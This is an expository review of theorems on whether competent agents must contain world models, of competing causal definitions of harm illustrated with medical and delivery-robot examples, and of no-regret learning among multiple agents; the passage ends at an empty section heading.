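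The proof relies on these either-or goals. Suppose that whenever the maintenance robot turns a certain bolt, the bolt comes loose with probability 0.7, and that the robot can always tighten it and try again. We want to find this probability by giving the robot goals, without looking inside it. We ask it to press either a green or a red button and then turn the bolt ten times. If it presses green, it succeeds if the bolt comes loose at most k times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the bolt comes loose more than k times. The robot can't switch after pressing a button, so its first action is a bet on whether the bolt will come loose more than k times.

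| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | A perfect robot's bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

A perfect robot bets on "more than k" for every k up to 6 and on "at most k" from 7 onwards. Dividing the switch point, 7, by the ten attempts gives 0.7. This answer is exact partly by luck, because any probability between about 0.645 and 0.741 would have produced the same switch. With 100 attempts, the range would narrow to about 0.694 to 0.704.

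An imperfect robot can bet wrongly when the two chances are close. With δ = 0.1, it must choose an option at least 90% as likely to succeed as the better one. At k = 6 the worse option is only 54% as likely, so the robot must bet correctly and the switch stays where it was. With δ = 0.5 the threshold falls to 50%, so the robot could bet wrongly at both k = 6 and k = 7. The switch could then come anywhere from 6 to 8, and the estimate could range from 0.6 to 0.8.

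For a goal depth of n and a true probability of p, Richens and colleagues prove that

|estimate − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each attempt adds two to the goal's depth, because the robot has to turn the bolt and then get a particular result. The button adds one, so a goal with 25 attempts has depth 51. If p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error at that depth is at most about 0.105. At depth 5,001, or 2,500 attempts, it is at most about 0.011, so making the goal about a hundred times as deep reduces the maximum error by a factor of about ten.

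Even if a robot achieved only a hundredth of the best possible success rate on each of these goals, one could still calculate the probability from its bets to within 0.1 at depth 5,001. With so many attempts, one side of the bet is almost certain to win unless k is very close to the average, so choosing the other side would put the robot below even that low success rate.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. Suppose the bolt has a one in a thousand chance of snapping, and the robot can replace it each time. A perfect robot betting on 25 attempts would always bet that the bolt snaps at most k times, even when k is zero, and it would make the same bets if the bolt could never snap. Its bets would start to differ only at 693 attempts, or depth 1,387. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with some regret or a limited depth may not need to learn about unlikely events. Many serious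 accidents are unlikely, so a robot could be competent by this standard and still lack the information that matters most for safety.

The theorem doesn't apply to short-sighted agents because they only have to rank their options. If a robot cares only about whether a door opens on its next move, it just needs to know which of its two keys is more likely to work. It would choose the same key whether the chances were 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues construct a short-sighted agent that remains optimal for any value of the probability in question, so an observer can't infer that value from its behaviour.

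Such an agent can still carry information about its world. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much an outsider can learn about the environment from an optimal policy for a single goal. In a world with n states and m actions per state, the policy provides n log m bits, provided the goal doesn't value every state equally. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, the most that a list of one action per state can hold. Unlike a map of the environment, however, such a list is little help to an agent with a different goal.

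Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, which is a weak sense of "contain." They note that the proof doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table listing the right bet for every goal would satisfy the theorem.

The theorem makes trained networks easier to inspect, because an inspector needs only to give the network goals and record its first actions, though this could take a long time. A world with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 possible transitions, and testing each with 25 attempts would take about 50,000 either-or goals. A city street has far more states and would require more goals.

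### How good does the agent have to be?

The bound holds only if the agent keeps its failure rate low on the hardest goals as well as the easy ones, so the accurate estimate at depth 5,001 depends on a very demanding premise. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large class of agents cannot meet this condition at every depth. If a deterministic agent is less than optimal and chooses using only its goal and the current state, then for any failure rate below 100%, it exceeds that rate on some goal. Errors can compound as goals get longer. An agent that lost 1% of its chance of success at each step would keep about 61% of the best possible chance after 50 steps, but practically none after 5,000.

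Lu and colleagues propose to certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. A robot may understand stairs well and lifts badly, and its errors about lifts shouldn't weaken the guarantee about stairs. When the agent passes their test on a transition, one part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the depth of the goals. The other part depends on the failure rate δ and doesn't shrink with depth. It stays at about 0.03 when the true probability p is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. The test also requires the true probability as an input, so an inspector must already understand a staircase to check whether the robot does.

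Experiments suggest that agents can contain good world models even when they fall short of the theorem's premise. Richens and colleagues generated random worlds with 20 states and five actions, and trained agents on records of random actions in them. The agents failed completely on some goals at every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. But the models extracted from the agents had low average error, which fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

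In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) extract an agent's model of its world from its value estimates, which are its predictions of how well each action will turn out for each goal. Estimates for a single goal can fit more than one model. In a maze, for example, you can work out from the value of a move how far from the exit you will be afterwards, but not which of two equally distant squares you will be on. Adding goals in other places can resolve the ambiguity. They recovered nearly perfect models of a small four-room world from one goal when moves had predictable results, four when there was wind, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. They also found a correlation of 0.98 between an agent's performance and the accuracy of its model.

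### Dice, fog and memory

Santiago Cifuentes shows in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that an agent must learn about the world even if it sometimes acts at random, provided its failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a fair coin for every bet would always have at least half the best possible chance of winning, and its bets would carry no information about the world. Below that limit, randomness weakens the guarantee. For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, his bound on the error at depth 51 is about 0.19, compared with 0.105 for a deterministic agent. At depth 5,001, the bound with randomness falls to about 0.013.

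Cifuentes also shows that the agent doesn't need to see where it is. Even a robot in fog too thick to tell one place from another can achieve the goals he sets, because they are about its true position and have no deadline. After pressing a button, the robot can wander at random until it has turned the right bolt ten times, so only the button press requires it to know anything about the bolt. If the goals were about what the robot sees, and everything looked the same, even a perfect robot wouldn't need to know the probabilities. He adds that penalising the robot for taking too long might make the theorem false.

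Cifuentes also weakens the demand for generality. In the original proof, "at most six times out of ten" covers every possible order of successes and failures. He replaces this with a choice between two fixed sequences, such as one success or several failures in a row, so an agent can be competent at a much smaller set of goals and still reveal its model.

Nayebi replaces the bound on regret for every goal with a bound on average regret. The argument depends on how much a wrong bet lowers the agent's chance of success. If one side of a bet wins 70% of the time and the other 30%, an agent that always picks the worse side has a chance of success 57% below the best possible. An agent with an average regret of 5% on such bets must therefore pick the worse side less than 9% of the time. When the odds are close to even, picking the worse side makes almost no difference, so low regret is little evidence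 of what the agent knows.

Nayebi also handles hidden states differently. His agents bet on what they will observe, for example on whether the camera will show a kerb if the robot drives forward for three seconds. An agent with low average regret must predict most such results correctly, except where the chances are close to even. But yes-or-no bets can't reveal how confident it is, since an agent that puts the chance at 60% will bet the same way as one that puts it at 90%. Nayebi therefore offers the agent a choice between winning if the kerb appears and winning a lottery with known odds. An outsider can vary the odds and estimate the agent's probability from the point where it switches its choice. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and a perfect agent, the typical error is at most 0.05. The outsider learns what the agent expects to see, but those expectations may fit several accounts of what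 is behind the fog.

The theorem about memory, which applied to the prescription form with no box for allergies, also gives a minimum regret for an agent whose memory omits something it needs. Suppose a robot's camera shows the same empty street corner in two cases. In the first, a child ran behind a parked van five seconds ago, and there is a 90% chance that somebody will step out. In the second, nobody did, and the chance is 10%. If the robot's memory doesn't distinguish the two cases, its average regret across them when betting on whether somebody will step out is at least 44%, whatever it bets.

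Nayebi's result about regime tracking, his term for keeping track of lasting conditions, follows from the same reasoning. If the corner is busy in term time and quiet in the holidays, and the robot can't tell from the current picture which it is, its memory has to contain that information.

He derives what he calls informational modularity in a similar way. When an agent's tasks come in separate groups, such as steering and recognising faces, low regret limits how many of the distinctions relevant to each group its memory can lose. Even a single undivided memory would meet this condition if it kept all the distinctions, so the result doesn't support Golden's claim that an agent needs separate components for harm and goals.

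### Knowing the same things for different reasons

The theorems describe what an agent knows about the states or observations a theorist has chosen. If the theorist describes a warehouse only by the positions of its boxes and robots, a robot could have a perfect model of the warehouse, in the theorems' sense, without any information about whether a worker has hurt his back.

An agent can also perform its tasks without knowing some distinctions that the description includes. Richens and colleagues give an abstract case in which two things happen at the same moment and one causes the other. An agent can achieve every goal optimally without knowing which is the cause. It would need to know which is the cause if somebody interfered with one of them, so agents that adapt to altered worlds need more causal knowledge than agents that adapt only to new goals. Even that knowledge might not determine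 what would have happened in a particular case, as Nayebi proves for the bets in his own setup.

Averaging widens this gap. Suppose 1% of a robot's tests are about pedestrians. A robot with an average regret of 1% could fail every one of them and be perfect at everything else. Nayebi's guarantee for a group of tasks weakens as the group's share of the tests falls, and in this example it gives no protection. Someone still has to decide how much of the testing should be about people, because low regret doesn't determine that share.

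The theorems also don't distinguish good agents from bad ones. Nayebi proves that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same rich enough set of tests, and neither remembers more than the tests require, they must sort past events into the same groups in memory. Under those conditions, a nurse and a poisoner who can both predict the effects of every dose would differ only in how they labelled the groups. Letcher and colleagues found something similar in agents trained to drive a simulated car in a valley: those rewarded for reaching positions and those rewarded for reaching speeds ended up with nearly identical models. In another experiment, an agent learned only to move an arm to certain positions, but the model taken from it was good enough to plan for particular speeds. A model learned for one purpose can evidently serve another, which might be harmful.

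The 2025 theorem can apply to a robot that obeys harmful orders but not to one that refuses them, because its regret bound covers every goal up to the chosen depth, including harmful ones. Suppose we replace the bolt with a pedestrian's walking stick and ask the robot to squeeze past ten times, catching the stick either at most six times or more than six. A decent robot would refuse to do either. It would then have no chance of achieving the goal, so it would violate the bound, and we couldn't use the theorem to tell whether it understood the danger, even though it might have refused for that very reason. We could test what it knows separately from what it is willing to do by asking it to predict the collision, as in Nayebi's bets, provided that nobody then carried out the action.

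### Things that happen only once

The bolt experiment relies on the robot being able to tighten the bolt and try again, which is impossible after a death or any other irreversible harm.

Suppose each pass has some chance p of killing the pedestrian. The robot can't make another attempt after a death, so "more than six deaths in ten passes" is impossible, and betting against it reveals nothing about p. The same is true of "more than k deaths" for every k from 1 upwards. At k = 0, the robot chooses between ten safe passes and nine safe passes followed by a fatal one. The first nine are the same either way, so it only needs to know whether p is above or below one half. A robot that believed the risk was 1% would make the same bets as one that believed it was 49%.

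We could learn more from other bets, such as asking the robot to choose between one fatal pass and a run of safe ones. If the risk is 10%, a perfect robot prefers the safe run when it has up to 21 passes, and the fatal pass when the run is longer. So the theorem's method might extend to some irreversible events, but it would mean using the killing of a pedestrian as a measure of competence. Cifuentes uses goals of this form, but he still assumes that every state can be reached again. Lu and colleagues make the same assumption, as does Nayebi in his theorem about fully visible worlds.

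Nayebi's results for partly hidden worlds don't have this condition. The agent makes one bet about what will follow from one history, and the world doesn't have to return to an earlier state. The bet can therefore be about whether the man will still be standing after the robot squeezes past. If the tests include enough such questions with clear answers, an agent with low enough average regret must be able to predict irreversible harm. Checking that its regret is low is hard, because the evaluator can't run the fatal cases and would have to rely on simulations or records of past accidents.

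Letcher and colleagues also do not require that the agent can return from every state. But they assume the agent has accurate value estimates for every action, including actions a sensible agent would never take. A hiker can stay well back from a cliff without knowing whether the drop is 50 metres or 500. Similarly, an agent may act competently without the estimates that Letcher and colleagues use to recover its model.

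## Must an ethical agent be able to tell what harm it caused?

If a delivery robot squeezes past a man and he falls, he may reasonably ask whether he would have fallen anyway. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) argues that an agent that can't reason about such questions can't reliably avoid causing harm. The later theorems on world models, from work led by Jonathan Richens, derive what an agent must know from its success at tasks. *Counterfactual harm* derives it from a requirement about harm, so it comes closer to deriving something ethical.

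### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover on their own. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction that nobody can foresee. Either way 80% survive, so an agent that looks only at survival rates has no reason to prefer either treatment.

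Nobody who dies after treatment 1 would have lived without it, but some of those who die after treatment 2 would have. Richens and colleagues assume that the allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered untreated and those who wouldn't. Half of the 20% killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would then have lived without it. If only patients who were going to die anyway had the allergy, that figure would be zero, and if only patients who would have recovered had it, the figure would be 20%. A trial would show 80% survival in all three cases.

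They write, without citing a study, that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. Many people would probably agree with the doctors. But a patient choosing between the treatments has an 80% chance of survival with either, and she might not care which deaths the doctor caused and which the disease caused.

### Harm compared with a default

The definition of harm builds on what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account. On this account, an action harms someone if she would have been better off had the agent not done it. Richens and colleagues compare the action with a chosen default action, which may or may not be doing nothing:

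harm = expected value of max(0, U(outcome under the default) − U(actual outcome)).

U (utility) measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. The expected value averages over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit instead of the harm. Harm can't fall below zero, so saving one patient doesn't cancel out the harm of killing another.

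They prove that an action's expected utility minus the default action's expected utility equals the action's expected benefit minus its expected harm. If the default is no treatment, survival is worth 1 and death is worth 0, the treatments compare as follows.

| | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

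An agent that maximises expected utility considers only the last column. It becomes averse to harm if it instead maximises U − λ × harm, where λ is the strength of the aversion. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7, and the agent accepts extra harm only if the extra benefit is at least twice as large. In general, the extra benefit must be at least 1 + λ times as large as the extra harm.

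Harm aversion can lead to more deaths. Suppose a third treatment kills nobody, cures half of all patients and does nothing for the rest, so that 75% survive. An agent with λ = 1 would choose it over treatment 2, although 50 more patients in every thousand would die. People have long disagreed about how much worse it is to kill than to let die, and the mathematics doesn't determine λ, so somebody has to choose it. It can be negative, in which case the agent will sacrifice utility to cause more harm.

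Harm aversion also differs from ordinary caution. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and can expect a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, cancel the investment and return her $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received. A risk-averse assistant, which penalises variable returns, never makes the trade. If it is cautious enough, it cancels the investment, because it treats market variation as something it caused. A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone, so it counts no harm from the trade. But unless λ, the weight it gives to harm, is about 12 or more, it multiplies her stake by 20 instead, at an expected harm of about $158.

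### Why scoring outcomes isn't enough

Richens and colleagues prove that no factual objective can replace counterfactuals in all circumstances. A factual objective is any score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. A designer therefore can't reliably avoid counterfactuals by penalising deaths after treatment 2 more heavily than deaths after treatment 1, or by training the agent on feedback from doctors.

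An action is strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. According to one theorem, for any factual objective, the way actions lead to outcomes can change so that a strictly harmful action gets a top score on that objective. Retraining the agent after the change doesn't help. The theorem assumes that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. It also requires a default action and at least two others, and the outcome has to matter enough that the best result of any of these actions is better than the worst result of any other. That excludes, for example, a patient who would rather die treated than live untreated.

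The proof keeps every survival rate the same and changes only who dies. Suppose treatment 1 works as described in one hospital, so it harms nobody and treatment 2 is needlessly harmful. In another hospital, treatment 1 still saves 80%, but the 20% who die would all have recovered untreated, so it causes twice as much harm as treatment 2. The two hospitals have identical records, so any factual objective must rank the treatments the same way in both, and it will be wrong in at least one. Scoring them equally doesn't help, because the agent might then choose the more harmful one.

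The argument works only if the agent has to choose between the two treatments. An agent rewarded only for taking the default action has a factual objective, but it can never be strictly harmful, because no action does harm compared with itself. A doctor who never treats anyone is an exception to the claim that every factual objective eventually leads to needless harm, though she would be useless to most patients. The theorem also proves only that a bad change in circumstances exists, not how likely one is.

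The harm-averse agent does better because Richens and colleagues give it a correct causal model of its hospital. With only the survival records, it couldn't tell the two hospitals apart either. So the theorem shows that these records lack information a harm-averse agent needs, and changing the agent's objective doesn't supply it.

### A lower dose of an antipsychotic

To see how much harm aversion might matter in practice, Richens and colleagues used a published model, taken from a meta-analysis of randomised trials, of how symptoms respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. They measured harm against taking no drug. The dose that maximised average improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With harm aversion set to λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Accepting 0.2% less improvement halved the expected harm, and accepting 2% less reduced it by 90%.

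These percentages make the effect sound larger than it is. With the reported parameters, a dose of 19.3 mg improves symptoms by an average of about 10.4 points, and the expected harm is only about 0.005 points, which helps explain why it took such a large λ to move the dose by 2 mg. The calculation also assumes that whatever else affected a patient's symptoms would have affected them equally at either dose, which no trial can check directly.

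They use the same model to illustrate their theorem. A risk-averse rule looks safe here because it also favours lower doses. But if symptoms varied widely among untreated patients and less at higher doses, the rule would choose a dose that was less effective and more harmful than the one with the best average result.

### What perfect prediction leaves open

Nayebi proves that an agent need not learn counterfactuals, however good it is at predicting. Suppose that on each of two streets, a robot can pass a man on his left or his right, and he falls half the time either way. On the first street, the man is unsteady on some days, and on those days he falls whichever side the robot takes. On the second, he sways left or right at random as the robot approaches, and he falls if the robot is on that side. If he falls when the robot passes on his left, passing on his right would have saved him on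 the second street but not on the first.

A robot could predict the chance of a fall perfectly without knowing which street it was on. Nayebi's proof has the same structure, with a hidden coin toss in place of the man. So an agent that performed optimally on all of Nayebi's prediction tasks for fully visible worlds might still not know what would have happened had it acted differently. The exception is a world where the result of each action is certain, because a correct prediction there is also a correct counterfactual.

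REE's self-attribution comparator has the same limitation, because it only compares predictions. On both streets, the predicted harm is the same whether the robot passes on the left or the right, so it would attribute none of the fall to its choice, even when passing on the other side would have prevented it.

Capable agents may still have counterfactual knowledge. A robot that saw the man sway could work out that he would have been safe on the other side. Predictions alone can also come close to establishing whether the agent caused the harm. If the man falls 90% of the time when the robot squeezes past and 1% of the time when it stops, we can reuse the reasoning that gave a minimum for Ann's aspirin. When he falls as the robot squeezes past, it is at least 98.9% likely that he would have stayed on his feet had it stopped. Predictions leave the most doubt where bad outcomes are common whatever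 the agent does, as in a hospital. There, an agent could pass every one of Nayebi's tests and still not know which deaths it had caused.

Outsiders have a similar problem finding out what an agent believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an agent that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions and chooses what it expects to be best. It proves that an observer can't work out from the agent's behaviour exactly how much harm the agent thinks its decisions cause, but can narrow the range. For example, an inspector who watched a delivery robot for a year might still not know whether it believed it had hurt anyone.

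### Better off than what?

The definition of harm requires a default action, and choosing one often involves an ethical judgement. Richens and colleagues discuss a case in which Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. He would have been happier with them, but few people would say that she harmed him. To match this judgement, they set the default to keeping the clubs. But if Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, they set the default to handing over the clubs, so her inaction harms him. The clubs and Bob's happiness are the same in both cases, but in the second Alice owes him the clubs.

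Richens and colleagues insist that the default is only a baseline and needn't be the morally preferable action. The formula does work with any baseline, but getting an answer that most people would recognise as harm often requires knowing the agent's duties first. They leave that to whoever uses the definition, and this is where a normative premise enters the derivation. If a delivery company made squeezing past pedestrians the default, its robots would do no harm by this measure whenever they squeezed past someone.

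Comparing an action with a default isn't always enough. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so by the basic definition Alice didn't harm him, though she clearly wronged him. Philosophers call this kind of case pre-emption. Richens and colleagues handle it by tracing harm along particular causal paths. They ask what would have happened if Alice hadn't stolen the clubs and Eve had still done nothing, as she did in reality. Bob would then have kept his clubs, so Alice's theft harmed him.

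It is hard to know when to make this adjustment. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. Or suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, too far away to save him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Alice seems to have harmed Bob in the robbery but not in the shooting. Yet Richens and colleagues show that the same causal model, with the same utilities, describes both cases. They get the intuitive answers by holding Eve's behaviour fixed in the robbery and letting it vary in the shooting, reasoning that Alice fired in order to stop Eve. An agent that knew the whole causal model, and how good each outcome was for Bob, would still need to be told whether to hold Eve's behaviour fixed.

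### A rival definition

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could expect. An action harms someone if she ends up below that level and the action caused this outcome rather than a better one. An action can be a cause even if the outcome would have happened without it, as long as the action makes a difference when some other events are held as they actually were. This deals with the theft of the clubs without a special rule about paths, since Alice's theft makes a difference once we hold fixed that Eve stole nothing.

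Their companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), measures how large a harm is, with tipping as an example. Where a 20% tip is customary, they set the default utility at 0.2. If the best Alice could have done was a 5% tip and she left 1%, she harmed the waiter by 0.04. Custom sets the default here, as the shop clerk's duty did in the golf example, so this definition also needs somebody to decide what people are entitled to expect.

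Richens and colleagues reply that the broader notion of cause classifies some harmless decisions as harmful. In their example, a soldier is drowning and his officer doesn't try to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't. The soldier would have died whatever the officer did. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's decision counts as harmful under the broader notion.

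The rival definition also considers every alternative action. If we compare each death with the best alternative for that patient, the two treatments no longer differ in how harmful they are. Suppose that resistance to one treatment, allergy to the other and natural recovery are all independent, as Richens and colleagues assume. Then 16% of patients would die after treatment 1 but live with treatment 2, and the reverse is true for another 16%. This may be the right comparison for a doctor who could have tested for the allergy, but it seems less suitable for judging whether a drug is dangerous.

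Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general under their definition, but they expect real cases to involve only a few variables with a few values each. Richens and colleagues, however, point out that even their simple drug model has a continuous range of doses.

Other philosophers reject comparisons of this kind. Elizabeth Harman holds that one harms someone by causing pain, disease, disability, death or another bad state. A robot could apply part of her account by learning which states are bad and how its actions cause them, without asking whether the person ended up worse off overall. Richens and colleagues object that a thief who takes half of a lottery winner's prize harms her, though she is still rich. They also argue that causal claims themselves involve counterfactuals. If so, most of these accounts require some counterfactual knowledge,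 but they differ about which comparison the agent must be able to make.

### Could ordinary predictions do the job?

Some statisticians doubt that counterfactuals are needed. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) describe a made-up choice between three ways of managing latent tuberculosis. They rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

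| Option | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1); 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2); 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3); 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Suppose a doctor changes treatment whenever the new option would help at least as many patients as it would harm. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, so she switches to them. Weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones, so she switches again. By her count, neither switch did more harm than good, but at least two thirds of her patients would have been better off with no treatment, which is where she started.

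This is a serious problem for anyone who counts harmed patients and changes the baseline after every decision. The harm-averse agent of Richens and colleagues avoids it because it weighs how much better or worse off each patient is and can keep the same default throughout. Each option then gets a single score, so the ranking can't be circular. In this example, all three options have an average outcome of 3.5, so an agent with any aversion to harm would leave the patients untreated.

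Sawant and Stensrud prefer an interventionist definition, under which a treatment is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of standard care. A trial can measure this, and the definition never produces circular rankings. But it can't distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2, so it leaves out what anyone who thinks that difference matters wants to measure.

*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) replies to an example in which Mueller and Pearl claimed that only counterfactual analysis would detect a harmful treatment. According to the rejoinder, that analysis did better only because it used extra, non-experimental data. With the same data and under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions, an interventionist analysis always gives the same result on harm.

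In the allergy example, better data would let doctors avoid the harm without reasoning about counterfactuals. If they could test for the allergy, they would find that treatment 2 kills every allergic patient, while half of them survive untreated. They would then only need to compare survival rates among allergic patients. Without a test, they can't tell which patients to leave untreated. More accurate prediction won't settle whether it matters that some of those who die would otherwise have lived, because that is an ethical question.

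### Where the knowledge could come from

Since a trial can't settle counterfactual questions, an agent has to answer them indirectly, for example by assuming the worst. A trial gives an upper limit on harm, which for a life-or-death outcome is the smaller of the share who survive under the default and the share who die under the treatment. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can use this limit in place of the true harm and be sure of respecting its chosen balance of harm and benefit. But the limit is 20% for both treatments, so the agent would again have no reason to prefer treatment 1.

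An agent can narrow the range if it knows something about how the treatment works, for example that it never makes anyone worse. Doctors often know enough to suspect an injection without a trial if a patient's throat swells a minute later. In a simulator, a designer can go further by replaying the same event with the same hidden conditions and a different action. This gives exact answers for the simulated street, but their accuracy for a real street depends on how good the simulation is. Deep learning can also generate counterfactuals, such as what a brain scan of someone with multiple sclerosis would look like without the disease. The image may be convincing, but there is no real scan of that person without the disease to compare it with.

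Some systems can control harm without tracing every cause. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers software that helps an expert make a prediction. The software causes harm when the expert gets a prediction wrong with its help but would have been right alone. The paper's method looks for settings that keep the average harm below a limit the user chooses. This comparison is easier to define than most because the default is the expert working alone, and it is clear what counts as a mistake. A robot on a pavement has no such obvious baseline, and people could disagree about how bad an injury was.

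An agent's own decisions are easier to investigate than their effects. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) proposes a way to question an algorithm after it has done harm. Investigators pick out a critical moment from a record of its decisions, then analyse the program to find out what it would have decided in different circumstances. This helps them judge whether it intended the harm, since the method treats responsibility as requiring more than causation. But investigators could learn what the robot would have done if the man had been further away without learning whether he would have fallen if it had stopped.

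### Avoiding harm and answering for it

An agent can avoid causing harm without being able to tell what harm it has caused. A robot can keep its distance from pedestrians, for example, without considering counterfactuals. But an agent needs to consider them when every option carries some risk, as in medicine, and when something has already gone wrong. If a pedestrian falls and the robot can't tell whether he would have fallen anyway, it can't know whether it owes him an apology or should behave differently next time.

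An agent that has to answer for its actions seems, by definition, to need some ability to attribute harm to itself. That ability alone wouldn't make the agent kinder, since a poisoner could use it too. It also matters whose utility the agent counts. In the formula, U is the utility of a person Richens and colleagues call the user. If the user is the customer waiting for dinner, the robot can calculate exactly how much harm the delay did without counting the man on the pavement.

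## Does sharing a world with others force an agent to understand them, or to care?

A delivery robot has to deal with people to cross a busy pavement, but this won't necessarily make it care about them. Caring would take three separate steps. The robot would have to predict what people do, for instance that a man with a walking stick is about to step left. It would have to represent what he wants and believes, for instance that he wants to reach the chemist's and hasn't noticed the robot. And it would have to give his interests weight, so that it would deliver a dinner late to spare him a fall. An agent can stop after the first or second step. A weather forecaster predicts storms without supposing that they want anything, and a pickpocket can know where his victim is looking without giving any weight to the victim's interests.

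### Predicting people without understanding them

The theorems about world models concern one agent and its environment, so they cover pedestrians only as part of the environment. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) explains that this is legitimate when an agent knows for sure how everyone else will act, because it then faces an ordinary single-agent problem with their behaviour built into the rules of its world. If a pedestrian always steps left when a robot comes within two metres, the robot can treat that as a fact about the street, like the height of the kerb. A robot competent enough for the theorem of Richens and colleagues to apply would have to contain information that predicts the step, but not the pedestrian's reasons for taking it.

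Unlike kerbs, people soon change how they behave. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes two difficulties. Everyone keeps adapting, so an agent's records come partly from behaviour that others have since abandoned. Everyone may also be modelling everyone else, so the robot has to consider what the man thinks the robot will do, what he thinks the robot thinks, and so on without limit. Richens and colleagues assume fixed rules, so their theorem doesn't apply to a street where people keep adapting. Nobody appears to have proved an equivalent theorem for such settings, showing that an outsider could calculate a model of other agents' goals and beliefs from the behaviour of any agent that does well enough among them.

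Some results even suggest that an agent can keep its regret low without understanding the others it meets. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews simple rules for playing against unknown opponents. Regret has a weaker meaning here: it is the gap between what a learner scored per round and what it would have scored by sticking to whichever single action turned out best. Suppose two robots from rival firms meet in the same doorway every day. Each goes left or right, and the learner scores 1 if it gets through and 0 if it doesn't. Under a rule called exponential weights, the learner is more likely to choose a side the higher the total score that side would have given it so far. Its expected regret after n meetings is at most 2√(ln 2 / n), which is about 0.17 after 100 meetings and 0.017 after 10,000. This holds even if someone programmed the other robot to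 get in the way. The learner needs to know what it would have scored on each side, but not what the other robot is trying to do, or even that there is another robot.

However, this standard is easy to meet. If the other robot alternates between left and right, either side works half the time, so a learner that gets through half the time has no regret. A robot that noticed the pattern would get through every time. An opponent who understands some of these rules can also steer the learner, and do better than he could by committing to a fixed strategy and letting the learner respond. A learner can prevent this without understanding the opponent. Hartline explains that the opponent can't gain this advantage over a stricter kind of learner, one that would not have done better by replacing every use of one action with another. Programmers can convert any ordinary no-regret rule into a rule that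 meets this stricter standard.

Players can even settle into stable patterns without knowing what the others want. According to *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013), some learning rules reach a correlated equilibrium in every game without any player knowing the others' payoffs. In a correlated equilibrium, nobody gains by departing from the joint pattern, as when drivers obey a traffic light. A Nash equilibrium, in which players choose independently, is harder to reach. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) describes an earlier finding that, in one game, simple learners of this kind never reach the only Nash equilibrium. Later work solved this problem by letting each learner forecast the others' next actions, still without knowing their goals. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) proves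 that no single learner of this later kind leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. But an agent can miss an equilibrium without earning any less, so this doesn't show that a successful agent must know what others want.

### When it pays to know what others want

The closest result is about evolution. In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, Robalino and Robson (2014) model players who take turns in a game whose outcomes keep changing. Naive players treat each new situation as unlike any other and learn only from their own past results in it. Sophisticated players watch what others choose, work out what they prefer, and use this in situations nobody has met before. Suppose a game has two moves with two options each, so that it can end in four ways, and each ending is assigned one of 20 outcomes. That makes 160,000 different games, but to predict the second player in all of them,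 the first needs to know only which outcome she prefers in each of 190 pairs.

They prove that if new outcomes arrive at an intermediate rate, the players who learn preferences and make the best use of them will take over the population, even if their sophistication slightly lowers their payoffs in every game. If new outcomes were rare, naive players would have time to learn every game, and if they came too fast, nobody could keep up. But the proof compares particular strategies, so it doesn't show that every successful agent must represent preferences. And a robot that travels the same few streets every day may not encounter enough new outcomes for the argument to apply.

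### Saying what others know and acting on it

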